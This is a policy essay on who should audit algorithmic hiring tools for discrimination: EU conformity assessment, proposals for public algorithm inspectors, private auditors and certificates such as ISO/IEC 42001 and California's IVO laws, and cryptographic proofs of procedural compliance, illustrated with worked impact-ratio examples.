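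The TÜV association, which represents Germany's large testing companies, wants independent bodies to test more high-risk systems. The main argument is that the provider has an interest in the result. A company that has spent two years on a hiring tool and has customers waiting will be tempted to find the remaining risk acceptable. It also chooses the test data and the threshold. An outsider might ask why the threshold is 0.70, or notice that the test data left out the applicants for whom the tool works worst.

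The association's members sell testing and would gain business from a wider duty to use outside assessors. That is a good reason to be sceptical of the association's estimates of how much testing society needs, but it doesn't remove the provider's conflict of interest.

There is no direct evidence yet on which side is right about AI, because the procedure hasn't begun. Experience with other products favours more outside checks, since a company that makes a false declaration has a good chance of not being caught. But an outside assessor would also struggle without standards. It would have to substitute its own opinion of a ratio of 0.72 for the provider's, and a second assessor might disagree.

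Outside assessors would be most useful for the work that doesn't require such an opinion. They could recalculate the selection rates from the raw data, check that the documentation describes the version on sale, and try the tool on applications the company hasn't chosen. The Commission could require this without a new law. Article 43 allows it to extend the Annex VII procedure, "or parts thereof", to hiring tools and the other listed uses, unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

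Before doing so, the Commission has to consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Since the rules for hiring tools start in December 2027, the Commission is unlikely to have much evidence on internal control before 2029.

### Products and decision systems compared

Whoever does the assessment, a hiring tool differs from a typical product in ways that limit what anyone can establish before sale.

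| | Electric kettle | Hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| What could go wrong | A shock or burn, from a hazard that engineers can measure | An unjustified disadvantage for a group, which may be for a court to decide |
| What the examiner checks | A design that stays the same after sale | Software that the provider updates, used on changing groups of applicants |
| How to settle a disagreement | Repeat the test | Repeat the calculation, then argue about the justification |
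| Where the harm arises | Mostly in the product | Partly in the tool and partly in how an employer uses it |

Regulating measurable hazards also requires judgment, so they differ less sharply from contested rights than they seem to. Someone had to decide that retinal software could miss about one sick patient in eight, but the FDA could make that decision once for all the patients in the group it had defined. Under EU law, by contrast, a hiring practice that puts women at a particular disadvantage can still be lawful if it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Whether the practice is lawful can differ from job to job, even when one warehouse uses the same software to hire a forklift driver and an accountant.

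Updates are a familiar problem for medical software too, and the Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. A change in who applies for jobs is harder to deal with. If an employer starts advertising in a different place, the tool's impact ratio can change even though its code is the same.

Some of the testing is as repeatable as a test on a kettle. Two examiners with the same software, the same 1,600 applications and the same cut-off should both get 0.72. They could still disagree about whether the employer has a good enough reason for the gap, and repeating the calculation wouldn't settle that.

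The employer's choice of cut-off can matter as much as the software. Suppose that men's and women's scores follow bell curves of the same width, with women's scores slightly lower on average, and that the original cut-off selects 50% of men and 36% of women, a ratio of 0.72. If a stricter employer with the same applicants raised the cut-off so that only 12% of men passed, about 6% of women would pass, and the ratio would fall to 0.52. If a third employer lowered the cut-off so that 85% of men passed, about 75% of women would pass, and the ratio would be 0.88. Only the third employer would meet the American four-fifths guideline, although the software and the applicants are the same in all three cases. The provider could test the tool at several cut-offs before sale and warn employers about the strict ones in its instructions, but each employer would still choose its own.

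## The case for a dedicated algorithm inspector

Product certification relies on tests by the maker or by an outside body the maker pays. Some lawyers, politicians and campaigners want to add an algorithm inspector with legal power to demand access to a decision system. Under the best-known early proposal, though, a private profession would have done most of the work.

### Algorithmists under oath

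The academic Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and the journalist Kenneth Cukier proposed a profession of "algorithmists" in *With Big Data, we are creating artificial intelligences that no human can understand* (2013), an excerpt from their book on big data. They modeled it on accounting, which became a profession in the early twentieth century because companies were producing more financial information than most people could understand.

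Algorithmists would be experts in computer science, mathematics and statistics, and would take a vow of impartiality and confidentiality. They would check which data a company used, which model it chose and how it interpreted the results. In a dispute, they would have access to the algorithm, the statistical methods and the data behind the decision.

Some algorithmists would work inside companies. An employer's algorithmist, for example, would vet a hiring tool before the employer used it, and applicants who felt wronged by the tool would contact that person first. Others would work independently. They could audit or certify systems for paying clients, review a system when a court or regulation required it, and testify as experts at trials. A rejected applicant could also hire one to help challenge the decision.

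Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier presented the algorithmist profession as a market-oriented approach that "may head off more intrusive forms of regulation". The profession would write its own code of conduct, and clients could sue members who broke it. So an independent algorithmist could examine a company's hiring tool only if the company agreed, or if a court or regulator ordered the company to allow it.

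They argued that employees can be impartial about their employer, citing the data protection officers that German companies above a certain size have to appoint. They found that these officers had stayed loyal both to their employers and to their duty as reviewers. But German law makes such officers hard to dismiss, so their independence doesn't depend on professional pride alone. An algorithmist who had only a vow to rely on would be in a weaker position when the sales department wanted to release a tool with an impact ratio of 0.72.

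### An FDA for algorithms

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the American lawyer Andrew Tutt argued that the inspector should be a federal agency, and that companies should not be allowed to sell certain complex and dangerous algorithms until the agency had found them safe and effective for their intended use.

The agency would first sort algorithms into types and leave most of them alone. Tutt offered this scale as one possibility:

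| Type | Nickname | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White box | Follows a fixed set of instructions |
| 1 | Grey box | Not fully deterministic, but easy to predict and explain |
| 2 | Black box | Difficult or impossible to predict or explain |
| 3 | Sentient | Can pass a Turing test, meaning that a person who converses with it can't tell it from a human |
| 4 | Singularity | Can repeatedly improve itself |

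The top of the scale is outdated, since chatbots have passed versions of the Turing test and few people consider them sentient. The bottom is a more serious problem for discrimination law. The high-school diploma requirement in *Griggs v. Duke Power* would be type 0 if written as software. It was unlawful even though anyone could predict and explain its results. An agency that looked only at opaque systems would miss simple rules that exclude people.

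For the systems it did regulate, the agency would set performance standards. Tutt gave three samples:

- A self-driving car would have to be involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, with 95% statistical confidence, and cause fewer than 80 injuries over the same distance. The figures come from American road statistics for 2012.
- The developer of a stock-trading algorithm would have to predict the volatility of its returns with 95% confidence and report it to investors.
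- A tool that screens job applicants must not underrepresent any protected group by more than 20%, again with 95% confidence. This is the four-fifths guideline turned into a condition of sale.

The 95% confidence requirement makes these standards much stricter than they look. A car would have to drive about 265 million miles without a fatal accident to meet the first one, because a car that only just failed the standard would still have a 5% chance of doing that by luck.

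The hiring standard has a similar effect. In the original pool of 1,600 applicants, selecting 240 women would satisfy the four-fifths guideline, but the agency would need to see about 264 selected, a ratio of 0.88, to be 95% confident that the underlying ratio is at least 0.80. If an employer had only 50 male and 25 female applicants and selected about half of them, chance variation would be so large that no result could meet the standard for both sexes. A developer could solve this by testing the tool on thousands of past applications before selling it, but a small employer could never show from its own hiring that the tool still met the standard.

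The agency could also approve a system for some uses only. Tutt's example is a driving algorithm approved as cruise control for highways, with penalties for using it elsewhere. The agency might likewise approve a hiring tool for warehouse jobs but not for accountants, which would partly answer the objection that whether a selection gap is lawful depends on the job.

Tutt wanted approval before sale because he thought courts would struggle to deal with the harm afterwards. If a hiring tool rejects too many women, a plaintiff might never find out whether the cause was a programming error, the training data, discrimination in society that the data reflect, or chance.

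Tutt also drew on the history of drug regulation. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine containing a poisonous antifreeze chemical, without testing it for toxicity. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children, and the next year Congress gave the FDA the power to review drugs before sale. Tutt urged Congress to create the new agency before algorithms caused a comparable disaster, but it has not done so.

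The FDA's history fits self-driving cars better than hiring tools. Families and doctors notice when a medicine kills children, but a woman who doesn't get an interview seldom knows that software was the reason, let alone that it rejects women at a higher rate than men. Discrimination by software may therefore never produce the kind of crisis that led to the FDA's powers. That is a good reason to have someone look for it, but they would have to keep looking after the software is sold.

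### The Villani report's sworn auditors

The French prime minister asked Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, to lead a study of AI policy. Villani, Schoenauer and colleagues (2018) recommended a "sworn" audit function, a body of experts who could examine algorithms and databases and test them by any means necessary. The English translation calls this "official auditing", which omits the reference to an oath.

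These experts would act after the fact. According to the report, nobody could guarantee in advance how a machine-learning system would behave, because formal certification of such systems was still a research topic. Regulators in each sector would set the detailed obligations.

A case would begin when a court or an independent regulator was investigating a company, or when France's ombudsman, the Defender of Rights, referred a complaint. The experts could demand documents and data. They could also submit many invented CVs from men and women with the same career paths, and compare how many interviews and what salaries each group was offered. This would not require reading the source code, which Villani considered not always useful or even possible. If necessary, the authorities could force the company to open a special interface for these tests. The original French text adds a warning, missing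 from the English, that a company might give investigators a different version of the algorithm from the one it uses.

The result would be certified evidence for legal proceedings. According to the report, courts would often not accept outside observations of an algorithm's behaviour as sufficient proof. A woman who suspected the hiring tool of discrimination could show that it had rejected her and perhaps some friends, whereas the sworn experts could show how it treated thousands of applicants.

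Matched CVs would catch a tool that marks women down for being women, but not one that disadvantages them through a seemingly neutral rule. Suppose the tool gives points for five years' unbroken employment, and more men than women have this. If the experts submit 1,000 pairs of CVs that are identical except for the applicant's sex, the tool will select equal numbers of men and women, because the man and woman in each pair have the same employment record. To find this kind of discrimination, the experts would need records of real applicants, so their right to examine databases may matter more than the invented CVs.

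### Watchdogs in Britain, Germany and Switzerland

British proposals began with the problem of trade secrets. Before the GDPR took effect in 2018, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, researchers at Oxford and the Alan Turing Institute, called for an independent body to investigate automated decisions. According to IT Pro's *Calls for watchdog to prevent AI discrimination*, they had looked at cases in Germany and Austria, where most companies had to disclose only general information about how their algorithms worked, although both countries' laws on such decisions were considered particularly strong. A trusted third party could examine the details and tell a rejected applicant whether the company had treated her fairly, without revealing its secrets to her or competitors.

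Campaigners later took up the idea for social media. ISD's *Algorithm Inspection and Regulatory Access* (2020), from a British think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, called for new systems to oversee or audit the design of platforms' algorithms. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inspecting algorithms in social media platforms* (2020) went into more detail. It drew on a workshop where regulators, researchers and others discussed how to inspect algorithms that spread or fail to remove false claims about COVID-19.

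The participants wanted evidence of a company's policies, the processes that put them into effect, and the outcomes. For a hiring tool, these might be the employer's written selection criteria, its instructions to recruiters on when to overrule a score, and the selection rates for men and women. An inspector who saw only the policies would know what the employer intended but not what happened to applicants. The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore recommended powers to compel companies to provide all three, with penalties for missing the deadline. It also acknowledged that no method for such an inspection yet existed.

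Germany's Data Ethics Commission (2019), a panel appointed by the federal government, proposed that the inspector's powers depend on a system's potential for harm, which it divided into five levels. Systems at level 1 would need no special measures. Those at level 2 might be checked after deployment and need a published risk assessment. Systems at level 3, with "regular or significant" potential for harm, might need a licence. At level 4, the authorities might also get a live connection to the system for "always on" oversight. Level 5 systems would be banned in whole or in part. Existing authorities for each sector would do most of this work.

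The Swiss campaign group Digitale Gesellschaft proposed a single new authority instead. Under the proposal, set out in Sommer, Geppert and colleagues' *Position of the Digital Society on the Regulation of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2023), companies would classify the risk of their own systems, and the authority would collect complaints and investigate on suspicion. A company facing a complaint would have to prove that it had classified its system correctly. If it had avoided its duties by choosing too low a category, the authority could fine it based on its turnover. The group classed recruitment tools as high-risk but wanted compulsory certificates only for private products with a specific, easily standardised purpose, such as automatic defibrillators. It feared that companies would otherwise outsource their responsibility to whoever issued the certificate.

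### The designs compared

| Proposal | Before or after deployment | Who inspects | General or sectoral | Power to compel access | Legal force of the finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier | Both | Individual professionals | General | Only through a court or regulator | An expert's opinion or a private certificate |
| Tutt | Mainly before | Federal agency | General | Yes, and it can refuse approval if evidence is missing | Decides whether the product can be sold |
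| Villani and colleagues | After | Body of sworn experts | General experts, sectoral rules | Yes | Evidence for a court or regulator |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | After | Independent regulator, with outside experts | Sectoral (social media) | Yes | Basis for enforcement by the regulator |
| Data Ethics Commission | Both, depending on risk | Public authorities | Sectoral, with a shared expert centre | Yes | Can decide whether a high-risk system gets a licence |
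| Sommer and colleagues | After | Federal authority | General | Yes | Can lead directly to a fine |

Only Tutt's agency and the German licensing authorities could stop the hiring tool before it rejected anyone. The inspectors who act afterwards would let some unlawful rejections happen, but they could examine the cut-off a particular employer chose and the people who applied there. Since the same tool's impact ratio can vary widely with the cut-off, an inspection before sale can't replace one at the employer.

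The legal force of the finding also affects how certain the inspector has to be. Villani's experts could report a ratio of 0.72, explain how they had measured it, and leave a judge to decide whether the employer could justify the gap. Tutt's agency would have to decide in advance how large a gap it would accept, for jobs and employers it had never seen.

### Reaching companies that would never hire an auditor

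The strongest argument for a public inspector comes from Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction* and founded a private company that audits algorithms and awards seals of approval. She said that her clients tended to have good and thoughtful algorithms, while companies with bad ones "would never hire me to audit them" (Kayser-Bril, *The algorithm police is coming. Will it have teeth?*, 2020).

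Too few companies buy audits, and those that do are probably the more careful ones. Suppose that 100 companies sell hiring tools and 20 of the tools discriminate unlawfully. If the 30 most careful companies pay for audits, an auditor might find that 29 of their tools are sound and help to correct the remaining one. The other 19 unlawful tools would stay on the market, and nobody would learn about them from the auditor's excellent results. Lower prices or better auditing methods wouldn't help much, because a company that suspects it has a problem has good reason not to pay someone to document it.

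Even if the law required companies to buy audits, they would know when the auditor was coming and could prepare. Kayser-Bril argued that investigators need access to the real data and to the algorithms running on a platform's live servers. He compared these investigators to hygiene inspectors who turn up unannounced in a restaurant's kitchen.

The comparison with restaurant inspection needs some adjusting for software. A hiring tool may run in a rented data centre in another country, where a visiting inspector would see only racks of machines. The equivalent of a surprise visit would probably be an order to preserve the live version and its records before the company could change them. Only someone with legal powers can give such an order. Speed matters more than in a restaurant because a company can replace software in minutes and leave no trace of the old version.

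An inspector with legal powers can also get evidence that an applicant can't, such as the files of everyone who applied for the job Galina Meister wanted.

An inspector might still miss most offenders, since EU authorities have similar powers over ordinary products and check very few of them. The Swiss proposal deals with this by letting complaints guide the inspections, but people rarely complain about discrimination they can't see. An inspector would also need to make some random visits or follow up unusual figures in records that companies would have to submit.

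### One regulator or many

Martin Schallbruch, deputy director of the Digital Society Institute at the Berlin business school ESMT, rejected the idea in IT Pro's *Do we need an algorithm police?*. "A general algorithm regulator would fail," he said, because railways, pacemakers, police forces and schools all use algorithms and no single body could set the rules for all of them. He also expected it to overlap with data protection authorities, information security agencies and sector regulators. He thought it would either be ineffective or stifle innovation with too many rules.

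Tutt had anticipated this objection. He argued that the same algorithm might one day drive a car and fly an aircraft, and that two agencies could then regulate it differently. Lessons from one field would also be slow to reach the others. As for overlap, American agencies often share responsibility for an industry, and he thought companies would find it harder to capture two agencies than one.

Tutt's first point has become stronger since 2017. The same general-purpose language model can now screen CVs for an employer, answer customers for a bank and summarise notes for a hospital. If the model marks down people who write in a second language, three regulators could each spend months discovering the same flaw.

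Schallbruch is right, however, about a different part of the work. Judging whether a forklift driver needs five years' unbroken experience takes knowledge of the job and of discrimination law, which an employment or equality regulator is more likely to have than a general regulator.

Regulators have raised a related objection. Some told AlgorithmWatch, the Berlin research and campaign group that published Kayser-Bril's article, that they would rather build their own teams of data scientists than share one. They argued that much of the expertise needed to audit an algorithm depends on the context and can't be reused across sectors. They may also want to keep control of their own budgets and priorities, but their argument has some force. A data scientist who has spent years on credit scoring will know which variables commonly stand in for ethnicity in loan applications, but may not know which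 ones do in CVs.

Pay is a problem under either arrangement, because people who can test a large model can usually earn much more at the companies that build one than at a public authority. A general agency has some advantage here, since it could pool talent better than ten agencies or fifty states, as Tutt argued. An office with 30 data scientists can have one specialist in language models and another in sampling. If the same 30 were split among ten offices, each would have three, which is probably too few to specialize this way, and could lose a third of its expertise when one person resigned.

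The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested that regulators keep some skills in-house and bring in outside experts, including academics, for particular inspections. This would ease the shortage, although consultants who inspect a company one year may hope to work for it the next. There is also some evidence that public bodies can recruit. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2021), in a response to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, praised it for building an interdisciplinary data and technology team, which had offered to support other regulators considering the same.

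### A shared technical unit

A third design falls between a single algorithm regulator and a separate team in every authority: the existing regulators keep their legal powers and share a group of technical experts. The Data Ethics Commission recommended this for Germany. A national centre of competence would hold the technical and regulatory expertise and help each sector's authorities, which would remain in charge, to monitor algorithms.

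A French official described a similar plan to Kayser-Bril in early 2020, and France set up such a unit later that year. In the official's example, the competition authority would demand data from online shops and ask the unit's data scientists to look for signs of price-fixing.

A case about the hiring tool might start with complaints to an equality regulator. The regulator would use its own powers to demand the records of all 1,600 applicants and a copy of the software. The technical unit would calculate the selection rates, submit matched CVs and remove individual criteria to see which one caused the gap. If the cause turned out to be the points for unbroken employment, the regulator's lawyers would ask the employer why the job required it. The lawyers, not the unit's statisticians, would judge whether the answer was good enough, and they could do so without having to understand the model.

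This division of labour answers most of Schallbruch's objection, because it creates no new regulator to overlap with the others. It also addresses part of the regulators' concern, since each would keep the staff who know its sector. Two regulators might still want the same experts at the same time, and a unit that belonged to no single regulator would be vulnerable to budget cuts.

British regulators have made some progress towards sharing expertise. Most respondents to the 2022 papers on algorithms from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) supported its work, and the forum reported widespread agreement that its members should pool their knowledge. But those members regulate competition, communications, data protection and financial services. The Equality and Human Rights Commission deals with discrimination in hiring, and research cited by the Ada Lovelace Institute found gaps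 in both its resources and its mandate for making sure that algorithms comply with the law. A shared unit could lend such a regulator data scientists, but only Parliament could give it the missing powers.

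## The case for private auditors and voluntary certificates

A public inspector can examine only as many systems as it has staff for. Supporters of private auditing think independent audit firms could cover many more.

An audit firm can recruit as soon as it has clients and can pay whatever its fees allow, while a public authority needs a budget and sometimes a new law. In the UK, AI assurance, which means checking AI systems and reporting whether people can trust them, is already a fairly large industry. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), 524 companies worked in the sector in 2024, and it employs about 12,500 people. Those figures cover many kinds of work, and independent firms make up a relatively small part of the market. These firms also struggle to find people who understand machine learning, law and standards. Private firms can probably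 grow faster than an inspectorate, but both need the same scarce experts.

Private auditors may also learn faster than regulators. A firm that examines 40 hiring tools a year soon knows where they tend to go wrong, whereas an equality regulator might investigate two. Competition gives firms a reason to develop better tests, although it can also reward the least thorough auditor.

Financial auditing is the main evidence that a profession paid by the companies it examines can still serve the public. Investors rely on audited accounts. But financial auditors work under strict rules, some of them adopted after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts. In 2002 Congress created a board to register audit firms, set auditing standards and inspect the firms' work. Congress also barred auditors from selling many other services, such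 as bookkeeping, to the listed companies they audit.

Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, want a similar system for AI. The government would require audits and oversee the auditors, who would follow set standards. The comparison with finance therefore supports compulsory, supervised auditing much better than it supports voluntary certificates.

Farley and Lansang's own example also shows how easily an auditor can lose independence. Their imaginary auditor finds that an insurer overcharges people in some parts of town because its AI system relies on old data about young drivers. The auditor then plans the remedy, and later audits check that the insurer complies. If she did those audits too, she would be judging her own plan, which independence rules in finance try to prevent.

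### The hiring tool in a criterion audit

Lam and colleagues developed a version of their criterion audit for hiring software, based on a New York City law that requires bias audits. This version has 14 published criteria: eight about the analysis of selection rates, three about who is responsible for bias, and three about risk assessment.

The auditor starts by interviewing the software company's staff, or sending them a questionnaire, to learn what the tool does and how employers use it. The company then claims that it meets each criterion and submits evidence. For the hiring tool, this would include the records of the 1,600 applicants, the impact ratio calculation, and a document naming someone authorized to change the product if it proves biased.

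Much of the auditor's work is questioning choices the company made before it calculated anything. Suppose the company left out 150 applications as incomplete, 100 from women and 50 from men, all of which the tool had rejected. The selection rate would rise to 43.2% for women (216 of 500) and 52.6% for men (500 of 950), raising the impact ratio from 0.72 to 0.82. The arithmetic would be correct, and the tool would appear to meet the four-fifths guideline. An auditor would catch this only by asking how the company had chosen its data.

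The company also has to justify how it defines "selected". Lam and colleagues give the example of software that shows candidates in pages, which makes those on the first page much more likely to hear from a recruiter. If recruiters open only the 200 highest-scoring files, the other 516 applicants above the cut-off gain little from passing it. Under the bell curves used earlier for men's and women's scores, those 200 applicants would include about 151 men and 49 women, a ratio of 0.54. The auditor who reads the risk assessment should therefore describe the page layout to the auditor who checks the statistics.

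Next, the auditor checks that the evidence is genuine. She might watch the company repeat its calculation, or compare the number of applicants in its file with the number in the system's log. She then gives an opinion on each criterion and on the audit as a whole.

The audit report should state the level of assurance, an idea borrowed from finance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to state that the company met the criteria. For limited assurance, she does less work and says only that she found nothing to suggest otherwise. Neither is a guarantee, and a buyer who sees only the word "passed" can't tell which level the auditor gave.

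A tool with a ratio of 0.72 could pass this audit. The criteria require the company to calculate the ratio properly and disclose it, but none of the 14 sets a minimum. The certificate would give an employer useful evidence that the figure is reliable, but not that it's legally acceptable. An auditor could add a stricter criterion, such as a ratio of at least 0.80 or a study showing that the scores predict job performance, but she would then be choosing a legal standard herself.

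Lam and colleagues designed the procedure for auditors who review the company's own tests. They argue that reviewing tests is more efficient than running them, and that an auditor who ran the tests herself would lack the distance to judge them. But they accept that direct testing may be a better safeguard against rubber-stamping. For the hiring tool, it seems best for the auditor to recalculate the selection rates herself and review the company's work on everything else.

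They also want auditors to publish the criteria, the result for each one and the final opinion. Most algorithm auditors publish neither their methods nor their results, often because they have signed confidentiality agreements with their clients.

### What the main certificates cover

A company that wants a certificate can choose from several, and they cover very different things.

| Certificate | What the examiner checks | Who issues it | What it could tell a rejected applicant |
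|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR certification | A particular use of personal data | An accredited certifier or a data protection authority | The employer's use of her data met approved criteria |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's procedures for managing AI | A certification company | The software company has a system for dealing with risks |
| Malta's state scheme | A particular technical system | A public authority, after a registered auditor's review | The tool matches its technical description |
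| O'Neil's seal | A particular algorithm | Her private company | One audit company found the tool acceptable |

Articles 42 and 43 of the GDPR set up a voluntary system for certifying how organisations use personal data. Data protection authorities approve the criteria, and a certificate lasts up to three years. An employer could seek one for its use of software to screen applicants. The certifier might check that applicants know about the software and that a recruiter can reverse a low score, neither of which an analysis of selection rates would show. The certificate doesn't reduce the employer's legal responsibility, although a data protection authority can take it into account when setting a fine.

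The GDPR took effect in 2018, but the first national certification scheme under it, in Luxembourg, and the first EU-wide seal, Europrivacy, both date from 2022.

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, has become the best-known certificate for AI. It covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for assessing risks and correcting problems. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic had both announced certificates by January 2025.

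Such a certificate is weak evidence about any one product. The organisation chooses which of its activities the certificate covers, and the auditor examines a sample of records to see whether staff follow the procedures. Suppose the software company measures the ratio of 0.72, records its reasons for accepting it and gets the right manager to sign. It has followed its procedure and can keep its certificate, even if a court would find those reasons inadequate.

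Workday, which sells hiring software, announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in 2025. That May, a federal judge in California allowed a nationwide collective action to go ahead over the claim that Workday's screening tools disadvantage applicants aged 40 and over. The certificate covers only the company's procedures, so it can't show whether that claim is true.

A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the companies that issue these certificates. ICAEW explains that the standard covers skills, independence and confidentiality, and that no one person naturally has all the skills such an audit needs. Accreditation bodies can also use the standard to assess certifiers. In September 2025 the UK's national accreditation body, UKAS, was still piloting this work.

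Malta's scheme certifies the technology itself. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority, created in 2018 mainly with blockchain in mind, later opened its voluntary certification to AI, but the scheme has stayed small. A registered auditor compares the system with a detailed description of what it should do. The scheme also requires a "forensic node", which records the system's activity so that investigators can reconstruct it later. For a hiring tool, that record could be more useful than the certificate.

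In 2018, O'Neil's company gave its first seal to Rentlogic, which grades apartment buildings in New York. The company both conducts the audit and awards the seal, so the seal's credibility depends largely on O'Neil's reputation. Trade bodies have entered the market too. ABC UK's *ABC, AAM partner to advance trust in AI across global media* announced an "ethical AI" certificate for media and advertising companies.

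### How to make auditors reliable

An employer choosing among these certificates needs a way to tell good auditors from bad ones. The UK government considered three options in its 2025 roadmap. Professional bodies could certify or register individual auditors, specialists could certify a procedure such as a bias audit, or UKAS could accredit whole firms.

It chose to start with individuals. Certificates of competence in AI assurance already existed, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issued them. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that audit firms rely on in-house training, because the relevant courses are expensive and few are of practical use to auditors. A private firm may therefore train auditors quickly, but its clients have little evidence of how well it trains them.

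The government thought the market was too immature to benefit fully from the other two options. Accreditation needs standards to assess firms against, and few exist so far. Certifying a procedure could suggest that experts agree on the best method when they don't, and would make the method harder to improve. Certification can also be slow and expensive. In cybersecurity, certification under the Common Criteria scheme takes six months to a year on average, and many firms have opted out because of the cost.

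In June 2026 the government launched a consortium to develop the profession. BCS, the UK's chartered institute for IT, leads it, and the members include UKAS, BSI and the Ada Lovelace Institute. In its first year the consortium is due to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a process for registering auditors, a skills framework and a description of the information auditors need from their clients. The description matters because companies often refuse to share training data or other confidential material.

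Work on the code and the framework was under way by September 2026, according to *One year on* (2026) by techUK, the technology industry's trade association. But the sector still had no agreed skills framework and no professional body to uphold standards.

The roadmap excludes the certification of AI products. If the plan succeeds, British employers will be able to check whether the person who audited a hiring tool is qualified, but the plan won't create an official certificate for the tool.

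Lam and colleagues also discuss who should set the standards for audits, and warn that companies could capture the process. In finance, accounting standards specify what a company's accounts must contain, and auditing standards specify how the auditor checks them. A new body could write auditing standards for algorithms fairly soon, on matters such as how to verify a dataset or when to recalculate a result. The equivalent of accounting standards would have to specify what counts as an acceptable hiring tool, including how large a gap in selection rates needs justifying. Professional qualifications can't settle that, because it's a question for legislators and courts.

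Each of these proposals adds another layer of checking. The applicant trusts the certificate because she trusts the auditor, and she trusts the auditor because she trusts the accreditation body. Lam and colleagues cite the accounting scholar Michael Power, who calls this the "regress of mistrust". Publishing the evidence would shorten the chain, since an outside statistician could then check the ratio without trusting the auditor or the accreditation body.

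### Independent verification organisations in the US

In the US, the most active proposals concern independent verification organisations (IVOs), private auditors that a government has approved to assess AI. As Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) described the original idea, companies would volunteer for certification against a heightened standard of care and get some protection from liability in return.

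The first version of California's SB 813, in 2025, would have protected developers in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. If the AI system had a certificate at the time of the injury, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person showed otherwise. CalMatters' bill tracker, *SB 813* (2026), shows that legislators later removed this protection. They also dropped a plan for a state commission to write audit standards, including minimum standards for complying with California law.

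Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker version on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for approving IVOs. An IVO can charge a market rate to the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. No company has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

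Removing the legal protection made certificates less attractive to companies, but it protects people harmed by a system that an auditor wrongly approved. The original presumption would probably have given the hiring tool's maker little protection, because losing a job opportunity is not a personal injury or property damage in the usual sense.

The law also lets each applicant for IVO status propose its own benchmarks and methods for the agency to consider, and it doesn't require an IVO to assess compliance with state law. A company could therefore get a favourable report from a state-approved IVO that had never looked at discrimination.

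A second law, signed the same day, regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California must set up a public register by 1 January 2029, and after that only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the law covers. They must follow rules on independence, and anyone can report misconduct to the state, which can remove an auditor from the register. The official summary lists no test of competence, so registration will identify auditors without showing that they are competent. An earlier version of the bill would have cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

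Other efforts are less advanced. Virginia passed a law in April 2026 that only orders a study of the idea, according to Fathom (2026), an organisation that promotes IVOs and sponsored the California bill. DLA Piper (2026) reported that two members of Congress have released a draft under which the federal government would license IVOs to audit the developers of the largest AI models. But federal AI legislation had stalled by September, and MLex (2026) expected other states to follow California in 2027.

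The federal draft would not apply to a small company that sells hiring software. California's much wider definition of a covered audit includes any audit of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. That probably includes checking a hiring tool against California's rules on job discrimination, so the tool's auditor would have to register from 2029.

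## The case for mathematical proof of compliance

An applicant who relies on a private certificate has to trust the auditor and whoever supervises the auditor. Some computer scientists want to replace part of that trust with mathematics. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) argues that a company or government agency can prove it followed its own rules without publishing them.

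Publishing the rules can do harm, though it sounds simpler. If a tax authority lists the signs of fraud it looks for, cheats will avoid showing them. Publication also doesn't show that anyone followed the rules. A woman rejected by the hiring tool could read its source code and still wonder whether a recruiter had moved a friend above the cut-off.

Kroll and colleagues aimed for what they call procedural regularity. It requires the decision-maker to fix the rule before knowing who the applicants will be, use the same rule for everyone, and be able to reproduce each decision afterwards. If a decision involves randomness, nobody with an interest in the result may control the randomness. A bad or unlawful rule can meet all these conditions.

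### Sealed envelopes and zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. An agency runs a file, such as its selection rule, and a long random number through a mathematical function that produces a short string of characters. It publishes the string and keeps the file and the number secret. Nobody can work back from the string to the file, and changing a single comma in the file would give a different string. If the agency later reveals the file and the number, anyone can rerun the function and check whether the string matches.

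An envelope alone is not enough, because the agency could put nonsense in it or refuse to open it. A court could punish the agency for that, but still wouldn't know what rule the agency had used.

A zero-knowledge proof deals with this by proving a fact about the contents without opening the envelope. In one common method, software turns the agency's calculation into a claim that two polynomials (expressions such as 3x² + 2x + 1) are identical. If the calculation is wrong, the polynomials differ. Two different polynomials whose highest power is one million have the same value at no more than a million points. If the checker picks a point at random from about 18 billion billion numbers, the chance that a wrong calculation passes is therefore at most 1 in 18 trillion. The checker needs only a few values rather than the whole calculation, and the agency masks those values with random numbers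 so that they reveal nothing else.

### Checking one rejection

Suppose a city's personnel office has 1,600 applicants for warehouse jobs. Its secret rule gives 10 points for each of the first five years of warehouse experience, 15 points for a forklift licence, and 20 points for five years' unbroken employment. Everyone with at least 60 points gets an interview.

1. Before advertising the jobs, the office writes the rule as software, seals it in envelope A, and publishes the string in the city's official gazette.
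2. When a woman applies, the office seals her application in envelope B. It gives her the random number for that envelope so that she can check that it contains what she wrote.
3. She has four years' experience and a licence, so the software gives her 55 points. The office seals her result, a rejection, in envelope C and gives her that number too.
4. The office sends her a zero-knowledge proof that the software in A, applied to the application in B, produces the result in C.
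5. She runs a free program that checks the proof, or asks her trade union to do it. She also checks that her envelope A is the one in the gazette.

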